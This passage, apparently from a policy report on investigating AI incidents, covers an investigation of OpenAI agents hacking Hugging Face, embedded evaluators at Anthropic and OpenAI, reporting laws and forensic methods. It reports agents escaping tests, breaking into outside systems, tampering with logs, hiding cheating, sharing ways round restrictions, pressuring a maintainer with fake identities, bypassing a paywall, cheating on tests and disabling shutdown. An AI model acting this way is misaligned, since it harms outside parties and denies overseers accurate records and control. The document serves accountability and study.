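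The investigators report that one analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart and that they did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two data sets. The model also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it described an agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a Hugging Face project without making clear that the attempt was deceptive. The investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them deliberately, though they saw no specific case of this.

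The investigators checked samples by hand, but they ran out of time to get through even the summaries. For example, they could not absorb much of the analysis from the final searches for agents evading security monitoring, so they used examples from the smaller data set instead. Using another company's model would have removed the risk of a model misreporting what copies of itself had done, but OpenAI would have had to send raw transcripts to a competitor's model, which it would probably have refused to do. A longer investigation with more people would have helped in any case.

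### OpenAI's own account

OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the investigators' report. OpenAI's report described much that the terms had kept from the investigators, including the activity in May, the alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The company conceded that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It hired the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers to validate key findings.

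Where the two reports overlap, they agree that the internal research model did most of the attacking and that the break-in ended on 13 July. Their agreement about the model's role is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both reports draw on records that OpenAI held. Hugging Face separately reported that it had cut off access on 13 July. The three investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their terms did not include confirming it.

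The public's knowledge of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI itself. According to the company, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand, as of 6 July, that the message board existed or why communication between agents mattered. Yet one of its teams had seen message-board activity in May, and responders had identified the board on 27 June. An outside investigator would want to know whom these employees told. Congressional investigators of the attack on the US Capitol answered this kind of question about Twitter by interviewing former staff about the warnings they had given. The investigators at OpenAI, however, had agreed not to assess the company's own investigation.

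OpenAI also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. This may well be right, since the investigators thought that one of these safeguards, which blocks dangerous hacking requests, would have stopped many of the agents' actions. But they mentioned this only in a footnote, because the question was outside the scope of their investigation.

Two months later, in October, METR reported on a partial check. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and had discovered several new vulnerabilities. They tested the system as it existed up to 21 July, the day OpenAI disclosed the hack. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected live systems, but METR has not verified the fixes.

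### Is METR independent?

The obvious criticism of the August investigation is that OpenAI, its subject, chose the scope. The company set the dates, approved the questions, selected the first records and made the final decision on what non-public information could appear. The text went through several rounds of redactions and comments from OpenAI, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to some of that feedback.

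The fullest attack on METR's independence concerns Anthropic. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replied that METR is not independent, has too few staff and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. Gyges quoted METR's admission that some of its staff "have strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argued that an accountant with such ties to a client would probably have to step aside.

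The point about authority is the strongest and applies equally to OpenAI. Either AI company could end METR's access, whereas a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Social ties are also a problem, though probably a common one in a field where few people have the skills to do this work. Wijk and colleagues' own account of unread analysis supports Gyges's point about staffing. More money may help, since METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months.

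METR has claimed less for itself than its critics suppose. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* says METR has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or that it provides "meaningful oversight or accountability". Others describe it in stronger terms. For example, AP (2026) called it "an independent monitoring group" when METR published findings on Anthropic in November.

Wijk and colleagues defended their investigation as "an excellent precedent", pointing out that OpenAI had brought them in while its own inquiry was still going on, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and answered their questions openly. They also included a redaction statement, which says that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where the text notes it. For example, OpenAI removed some context on how the main model was trained and used, and allowed only 30 direct quotations from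 the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version.

The report is much more trustworthy because it is open about its limits, but that openness does not make up for what was out of scope. The statement covers what OpenAI deleted from the answers to seven questions, but it cannot cover questions that nobody asked. The investigators also knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in. They acknowledged that this affected judgement calls in drafting and redaction, but they stand by their substantive claims.

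OpenAI deserves some credit for the outcome. On 3 August the investigators offered to proceed with the existing data if they could describe its gaps, and OpenAI accepted, saying that fuller records would take substantially more time. Nine days later it invited them back to study a more complete set. It could have kept its promise without doing so, and the falsified logs would then have gone unreported. But a precedent that depends on a company's goodwill offers little assurance about incidents in which the company has more to hide.

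### Employee-like access at Anthropic

METR had reviewed Anthropic's work on narrower terms before Amodei's promise. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the section on AI that speeds up AI research in Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and the way it framed its questions. This counts against the charge that METR cannot criticise a company that gives it access.

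Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under terms that were still restrictive. They saw only the internal version of Anthropic's August risk report, and the company could veto publication of the review or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. They called the review relatively lightweight.

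Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced a new arrangement under which a METR team works inside the company as embedded evaluators, meaning outside assessors with access like an employee's. EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that the six-person team had company equipment and workspace. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

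Anthropic reasoned that it cannot publish all safety-relevant information, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors, so it shows the evidence to outsiders who publish their conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that access is not enough without expert evaluators and tests that others can repeat.

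### The redacted evidence

On 5 November, METR published a large assessment of how much AI is accelerating Anthropic's research. It was not an incident investigation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

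METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In its opening redaction statement, METR writes that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk but that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR printed a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material included estimates of algorithmic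 progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a rival could use such details to train models faster. But companies could use the same argument to withhold many details that matter in an incident, and OpenAI gave commercial secrecy as its reason for limiting quotations from the agents' reasoning. The redaction statement still makes Anthropic's arrangement better than Meta's handling of the India assessment, which left outsiders to guess what the assessors had recommended. METR's readers at least know that the evidence exists, what kind it is, and that the conclusion rests on METR's judgement.

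METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team had also been discussing a job with Anthropic, and declined an offer. METR disclosed the conflict, and a colleague who did not share it reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

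Inside access revealed something outsiders could not have known. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but the company also considered a speed-up of more than two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who had read only the public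 report would have had little basis for that disagreement.

According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic confirmed that its model Claude had bypassed a paywall, without being asked, to collect Georgia vote counts for an internal statistics project. Anthropic also said that in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a Claude model had used fake identities to press a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. Amodei proposed in September that the role of embedded evaluators include reporting incidents, but METR's October and November reviews of Anthropic cover the company's risk reports and pace of research, and none reconstructs an incident.

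### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. On 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge of employee-level access. OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. He thinks Goodfire's work, which is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, looks a lot like contract work.

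METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards), including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed access. This work comes closer to the question about training that the August investigation had to leave out, but it covers only one selected run and may not include the model behind the Hugging Face attack.

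Apollo has published the most detailed terms. A team of six will spend four months examining whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect it. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and will list the questions it could not assess.

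The terms for interviews are more restrictive. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumour and misunderstanding, and a careful inquiry would look for corroboration anyway, but it would seriously handicap an investigation after an incident. If an engineer told Apollo that a manager had dismissed a warning, and nobody had written it down, Apollo could publish the account only if OpenAI confirmed it. The UN mission on Myanmar, which had no access to the country, could publish what its witnesses said without asking the army to confirm it.

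## What governments and parliaments can demand after an AI incident

Evaluators working inside OpenAI and Anthropic see what the companies have agreed to show them. A government can demand to see more if the law allows it. The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law requiring AI developers to report certain incidents. Officials learn from these reports that something happened, but they need separate powers to read the transcripts, question staff or run the model again.

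### Who has to report, and how fast

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 73 covers companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants. They must report a serious incident to a national regulator within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if it may have killed someone and 2 days if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. Before reporting, they may not alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone the high-risk rules to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The duty therefore applies to almost nothing for now.

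Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to makers of the largest general-purpose models, which the Act presumes to carry "systemic risk" once their training has used more than 10^25 calculations. These companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission. The Act sets no deadline in days, but the code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2025 allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm.

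Under California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, the developer of a frontier model must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a brief description and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers. SB 53 does not let the office demand transcripts or interview anyone. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised summary each year.

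New York's RAISE Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, and companies will report to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing amendments with legislators. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and moved the start date to 1 January 2027.

Shorter deadlines would probably have made little difference in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI announced its agents' role within two days of noticing suspicious activity on its own network, sooner than any of these laws would have required for this incident. It is harder to decide when the reporting period should have started, since the company's staff had missed earlier warning signs.

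A reporting deadline also never starts to run if nobody looks for incidents. In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked outside companies in three incidents during testing. The earliest took place in April and went undetected for about three months, as Casar (2026), a Democratic congressman from Texas, complained in a letter to the company. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Requiring companies to search their transcripts regularly would have helped more in this case than any reporting deadline.

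### The Commission's new powers

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information from a model's maker. If these are not enough to judge whether the company complied, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. For this it can request access to the model, including its source code, through the company's programming interface or other technical means. It can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. A company that refuses access or supplies false information can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

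Of the authorities described here, only the Commission has an express power to test a model after an incident. The August investigators at OpenAI could not run the model behind most of the attack. In a similar case, the Commission could at least order the company to explain why the model was unavailable.

The Commission may soon use these powers. Euronews reported in October that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

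The companies' best defence may be that the Act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before the company puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the tests from which the agents escaped. The argument is fairly strong for the unreleased research model behind most of the attack, and much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model.

The exemption also excludes "testing in real world conditions", but the agents' escape fits that exclusion poorly because the Act defines such testing as a planned trial outside a laboratory. The Commission has a better argument in the Act's requirement that companies notify it within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the systemic-risk threshold. That can happen during training, so legislators evidently did not mean to ignore models until their release. If the Commission loses this argument, its powers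 will be weakest over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about.

Even a successful case would be about whether a company broke the Act. To decide that, the Commission would have to establish some of what happened, but the Act does not oblige it to publish an account of the incident.

| Authority | Duty on companies to report | Power to obtain records | Power to test a model | Duty to publish findings |
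|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Yes, without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Yes, backed by fines | Yes, itself or through experts | None for a particular incident |
| California, under SB 53 | Yes, in 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | None for the emergency office | None | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 |
| New York, under the RAISE Act | Yes, in 72 hours, from January 2027 | Attorney general's general subpoena power | None | Yearly report by the new office |
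| Other state attorneys general | None specific to AI incidents in most states | Subpoena, which a court can enforce | None specific to AI | None |
| Committees of the US Congress | None | Subpoena | None | None, but free to publish |
| Committees of the House of Commons | None | Orders, hard to enforce abroad | None | None, but free to publish |

California is adding outside checks on AI, though not incident investigators. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more AI laws in 2026. SB 813 requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of new frontier models, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors by 2029. Congress has passed no incident-reporting law for AI developers. Platformer noted that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail about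 the hack as it did.

### What members of Congress got by asking

Members of Congress therefore began with letters. On 3 August the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of a House cybersecurity subcommittee asked OpenAI for a briefing (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026). A week later Rep. Greg Casar and 28 colleagues asked the company for much more and complained that it had not released the relevant logs (Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). He and 21 colleagues made the same complaint about Anthropic (Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information from Anthropic About Security Incidents*, 2026). House Democrats also wanted the chief executives to testify, but they were in the minority, and The Next Web described the Republican Speaker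 as the "gatekeeper" they had to persuade.

Anthropic replied on 24 August and OpenAI a week later. Neither supplied the logs. OpenAI mostly referred Casar to material that was already public, including a conference talk, a blog post and the report by METR and Redwood Research. Casar (2026) answered that "providing hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He listed questions that OpenAI had left open:

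- how often its models had reached the internet without permission during training or testing
- whether staff had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, as Reuters had reported
- how OpenAI had rated the models' danger under its own safety framework, and when
- whether it had told any law enforcement or other government agency about the incident
- what had become of the credentials and data that the agents took.

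OpenAI could probably have answered most of these questions without revealing anything useful to a rival, since the first needs only a number and the fourth a yes or no. Casar's demand for the logs is harder to support in full. Publishing raw transcripts of a successful hack would show other attackers how to repeat it, and might expose weaknesses at companies the agents had broken into. But the company could have offered to let members of Congress read the logs privately.

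Anthropic's reply was also incomplete, but it gave more detail about what its models had done. The company had reviewed 141,006 test runs. In one incident, a model called Mythos 5 recognised that publishing a software package would be a real attack if its surroundings were real, then "convinced itself that it was still in a simulation". Anthropic said the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar objected that no outsider could check this claim without the logs, and that the company had not said how many times in the past year models it used internally had exceeded their permitted limits. His objection is sound, although Anthropic had by then agreed to an independent review by METR.

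Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026) links to both companies' replies alongside his own. A letter with no legal force can at least put a company's answers and omissions on the public record. Casar gave both companies until 15 September to answer in full.

In September two senators wrote to Altman. One of them, Josh Hawley, the Republican chair of a homeland security subcommittee, opened a formal investigation. He asked 16 questions and requested internal communications about the leadership's decisions by 1 October. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he accused OpenAI of leaving important details out of its technical report and giving the outside investigators too little. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had investigated extensively and published a detailed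 report.

Sen. Blumenthal (2026), a Democrat, asked about a discovery outside the hack. Researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents had apparently used the site for weeks to communicate and to share ways around their restrictions. The researchers suggested that OpenAI knew by June and cut off access. Blumenthal asked OpenAI to explain by 24 September when it learned of this, why it had not disclosed it, and whether METR and Redwood Research had received the data. These are good questions because investigators could compare the public posts with OpenAI's records, as they had done with the message board. No written reply from OpenAI to either senator appears to be public.

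Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* that Hawley invited Altman to a hearing on 30 September and Altman declined. Congress can subpoena an American executive, so Altman's absence shows more about the weakness of an invitation than about the limits of the law.

The most detailed evidence about the hack came from *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). Painter, the president of METR, stressed that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done. He told the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test. The agents on the message board had found ways to cheat and then spent days trying to hide it, he said, and the attack on Hugging Face was "just an offshoot" of that larger effort. This makes the episode look more serious, because securing Hugging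 Face's servers would not have dealt with the cheating. But Painter could say little about why managers had let the test continue, which was outside the investigation's scope.

Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, worried that companies never report many such incidents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) describes Hawley's answer, a planned bill that would make technology companies pay for attacks by their agents. The prospect of damages would give developers a reason to prevent escapes, but it might also make them more reluctant to describe an escape in writing unless a separate law required it.

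Congress may use stronger powers in 2027. LaCasse reported in September that House Democrats had discussed creating a select committee on AI with subpoena power if they regained the chamber, which they did in November. Representative Bill Foster, one of the proposal's main supporters, will still have to persuade Democrats on existing committees to share their authority over AI.

### The unredacted METR report

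METR's November assessment of how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research left out most of its best evidence at the company's request. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the UK Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked for the reasons for the redactions and for the full text, which Anthropic has already shown to outsiders.

Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), its head for the UK and Ireland, repeated that the company had redacted the passages because they could help other AI developers. She accepted that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this "a trade-off, and one that we continue to assess".

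Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a narrower request for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a company may have good reasons to keep material from competitors but can still show it privately to a committee. This answers the objection Anthropic had made. The company could still doubt that the material would stay private, because a Commons committee published Facebook's sealed emails in 2018. MPs could reduce the risk of disclosure by letting a few members and a technical adviser read the report without keeping copies.

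If Anthropic refuses again, the committee can order it to produce the report, though the order might cover only what the company's British staff hold. The government's position on testing is no stronger. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that the company declined in September to submit its latest model to a British AI safety institute. That month, *OpenAI and Anthropic summoned to parliament as AI fears grow* (Koopman, 2026) reported that Parliament had called OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to an urgent hearing on AI safety.

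### Subpoenas from the states

State attorneys general can do more than send a letter, but the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues began with one on 3 August. They asked OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of material, including everything about the unreleased model and any earlier break-ins. The request was not a binding preservation order, but they warned that courts could penalise OpenAI for losing evidence if a lawsuit followed. They also told the company to stop testing its models on advanced hacking until it could show that it had such tests under control. A pause until the test environment is secure is reasonable, but a permanent halt would be a mistake because developers need these tests to learn how dangerous a model is.

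The Alabama Attorney General (2026) then announced a subpoena on 24 August, citing a "complete lack of oversight". The 16 requests in *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (Alabama Attorney General, 2026) cover much of what the August investigators had agreed not to examine. OpenAI must identify every employee who has raised a concern about the safety or security of model testing, and produce the related documents. It must describe its safety measures and disclose other unauthorised intrusions by its models, with no 18-day limit. It may not destroy relevant records, and if any are already gone, it must say who destroyed them, when and why. It must list any document it withholds as legally privileged and explain the claim.

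The subpoena has weaknesses too. It rests on Alabama's law against deceptive trade practices, and OpenAI could argue that a hack of another technology company did not deceive Alabama's consumers. It also asks for "all documents" relating to the intrusion and the tests, which makes it easy to object that the request is too broad, as Facebook did when it resisted Gambia's request. The instructions were clearly written for ordinary office files, because they call for an image of every page with searchable text. One transcript of two million tokens would fill roughly 3,000 pages, and the investigators at OpenAI had about 1,300 transcripts. Besides the right to receive them, Alabama would need software and people able to analyse them. There appears to be no public record of what OpenAI has handed over.

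A larger investigation, begun before the hack, concerns ordinary users. On 12 June, New York's attorney general, Letitia James, served OpenAI with a subpoena for 42 states, according to Harvey (2026), in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. It asks about advertising and how the company keeps people engaged. The coalition shows that states can pool their powers, which would help small offices that cannot afford their own AI specialists.

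A private lawsuit could also bring out records. On 29 September the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. It wants a court to bar the company and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not seeking damages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was serious. If the case survives, the court could order OpenAI to hand over documents about the test. The nonprofit would then face a problem that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised at the Senate hearing, which is that criminal laws traditionally depend on proof of human intent. No one at OpenAI appears to have told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

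## The evidence an AI incident leaves behind

A subpoena can only obtain records that still exist. Some evidence of an AI incident disappears within seconds, some survives until the developer deletes it, and some lasts for years but normally stays inside the company.

| Evidence | What it can show | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The agent's reasoning text and actions, in order | Until the developer deletes them |
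| Tool and network logs | Which systems the agent contacted and what came back | Live traffic vanishes unless software was recording it; saved logs last until the company deletes them |
| System prompts (the developer's standing instructions) | What the developer told the agent to do | Developers revise them, so old versions survive only if someone saves them |
| Access permissions | What the agent could reach | Settings change, sometimes during the incident |
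| Exact model version | How the same model behaves when investigators run it again | The file is stable, but the developer may update or retire the model |
| Training data and reward records (the scores that training gave the model's behaviour) | Whether training encouraged the behaviour | Often years, but usually only the developer has them |
| Internal messages | Which employees knew what, and when | Until the company deletes them |
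| Users' conversations | What users asked for, and whether the same thing happened to others | Often weeks; some business customers' conversations are never stored |

Old transcripts can reveal an incident months after it happened. In August 2026, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found test transcripts that its July search had missed. One of them, from January, recorded an early version of its model Claude Opus 4.6 breaking into other organisations' systems. If Anthropic had routinely deleted test transcripts after 90 days, this incident would probably have stayed unknown. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

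### Collecting the most perishable evidence first

Investigators of ordinary computer crime identify, preserve, collect and analyse evidence, then report their findings. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026) adapt these steps to AI in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, treating identification as part of collection. They argue that an investigation depends mainly on what the investigator can access and secondarily on the type of AI system.

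| Step | Full access ("white box") | Partial access ("grey box") | Outside-only access ("black box") |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify and collect | Model weights, training data and all logs | Logs, prompts, tool records and settings, but not the model's weights | Inputs, outputs and their timing |
| Preserve | Copy the weights and data, and record a digital fingerprint of each | Make dated copies of logs and databases that keep changing | Save each exchange with its time and the reported model version |
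| Analyse | Trace the behaviour to training data; compare weights with a known good copy | Match the logs against each other; replay the parts within reach | Test the system from outside, or study a substitute model |
| Report | Causes, with fairly high confidence | Probable causes, with the gaps stated | Behaviour only, with low confidence |

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's running example is an imaginary AI assistant that steers a financial firm's clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's developer traces this to corrupted training examples. The firm, which has only the logs and databases, can show that a suspicious database entry does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The regulator saves the harmful answers but then learns that the developer has already updated the model, so it can no longer check whether the model it tests is the one that gave the advice. Dehghantanha and Homayoun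 call the missing safeguard "model version attestation", a verifiable, time-stamped record linking a behaviour to the exact model and settings that produced it.

One scheme assigns more confidence to findings from fuller access, but the developer, who usually has the fullest access, also has the most to lose from the findings. So outsiders with partial access may be more believable even when they know less. The investigators at OpenAI, for example, had transcripts but could not run the main model.

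The rule is to collect the most perishable evidence within reach first, even if more durable evidence would be more informative. Investigators start with the activity in the chips running the model, followed by the full text in the model's context at that moment, live network traffic and the server's memory. They then collect saved logs, the databases the agent consulted, its stored memory and tool records, the model's weights and finally the training data. The first few items usually survive only if someone switched on recording before the incident. The last two survive well, but the harmed party can rarely get them. Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has yet tested their workflow across a body of real investigations.

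### System, context and cognitive causes

Investigators also need a list of possible causes, so that they know which records to request. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other fields that trace accidents through a chain of causes. They distinguish three kinds:

- System causes come from how the developer built the agent, including its training, its system prompt and the "scaffolding", the ordinary code that connects the model to its tools.
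- Contextual causes come from the task and surroundings, such as vague instructions, a broken tool or a web page with hidden commands.
- Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice something, understand it, choose a sensible action or carry it out. The label does not imply a human-like mind.

The January incident had causes of all three kinds. The agent gave its target the same network address as another machine, which made the target unreachable and the task impossible. It tried to abandon the exercise, but a fault in Anthropic's test software blocked the command. It tried seven more times. An unintended internet connection then let it reach strangers' computers, which it almost always treated in its reasoning as part of the exercise. A company that looked only at the last error might retrain the model and leave the broken exit command in place.

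Ezell and colleagues recommend that incident reports include the exact model and system version, the settings, the tools involved and a redacted log. They also recommend that developers keep more detailed records for investigators, including complete inputs and outputs for every component, a log of changes to each version, and the state of each tool before, during and after the agent used it. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. From public information, they could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden commands for the user's request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. The difference matters because a better filter might fix the first problem but not the second.

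The framework has no obvious place for managers. In June, OpenAI's responders advised that there was no need to stop the hacking test, and neither the model nor its surroundings explains that advice. Sidhu and colleagues cover this better because they also want companies to preserve organisational records, such as approvals, documented safeguards and the routes staff use to pass warnings upwards.

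### Rebuilding the timeline

Investigators start by putting the records in chronological order. In the most worrying of Anthropic's incidents, the prompt stated that Claude Mythos 5 had no internet access, but the test environment was connected by mistake. The model reached the internet at about its 30th action and had decided by its 69th to publish a malicious software package. It took over a thousand actions to get an account, then published the package, which 15 outside machines installed. The timeline of another incident suggests that an automatic shutdown triggered it. The machine the model was supposed to attack shut down after 24 hours, and the model then looked for it on the public internet.

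A timeline shows the order of events, which is not enough to prove cause, and it is only as reliable as the logs. Greenblatt (2026) recounts that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, points out that without cryptographic protection a tampered record looks exactly like a genuine one. A digital seal exposes any later change but not a false entry that the agent wrote before the sealing, so the recorder needs to be somewhere the agent cannot access.

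The reasoning text in a transcript records what the model wrote, but it may be a poor guide to why the model acted. In July, Anthropic said that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it believed they were simulated. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation, saying it should not have relied solely on Claude's stated beliefs. Its researchers had shown separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly noted this in its reasoning for about 1 per cent of them.

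Questioning the model afterwards is no more reliable. Mythos 5 normally acknowledged possible harm in 13 per cent of answers, but in 27 per cent when the researchers described the question as a private note. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compared what models said they would do with what they did. Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 83 of 120 coding tasks that contained a contradictory test. In 70 of those 83 it openly explained the conflict, so its account of a particular task could be honest even though its general prediction was wrong.

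The action alone is not a reliable guide either. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research website Alignment Forum, lists ten worrying behaviours with more innocent explanations. For example, some models disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, which looked like self-preservation. They stopped doing so when researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority over the problems. *Model Incrimination*, a 2026 conference paper, therefore draws hypotheses from a model's reasoning and tests them by experiment.

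### Running the model again

The first experiment is to rerun the model in the same setting, which shows whether its behaviour was typical. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an internal research model recognised a real company's name and stopped its attack. When researchers restarted the model from the same point many times, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs.

Rerunning an incident requires the exact model, the transcript, and copies of the files the agent was using. Even then, the results will vary. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), a forensic study of the agent OpenClaw, identifies three reasons. The model picks its words partly at random, the software may assemble its memory and files into a slightly different input, and outside services may give different replies. Doing more reruns averages out the randomness in the model's words,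 but it does not help if a website has changed since the incident. Investigators can have another model imitate the old replies, but the imitation may be unconvincing.

Simulations of an incident are also harder to interpret when the agent recognises the test. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, two newer Claude models took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 per cent of runs, against roughly 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. They were right, so the results do not establish how they would behave on the real internet.

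### Changing one thing at a time

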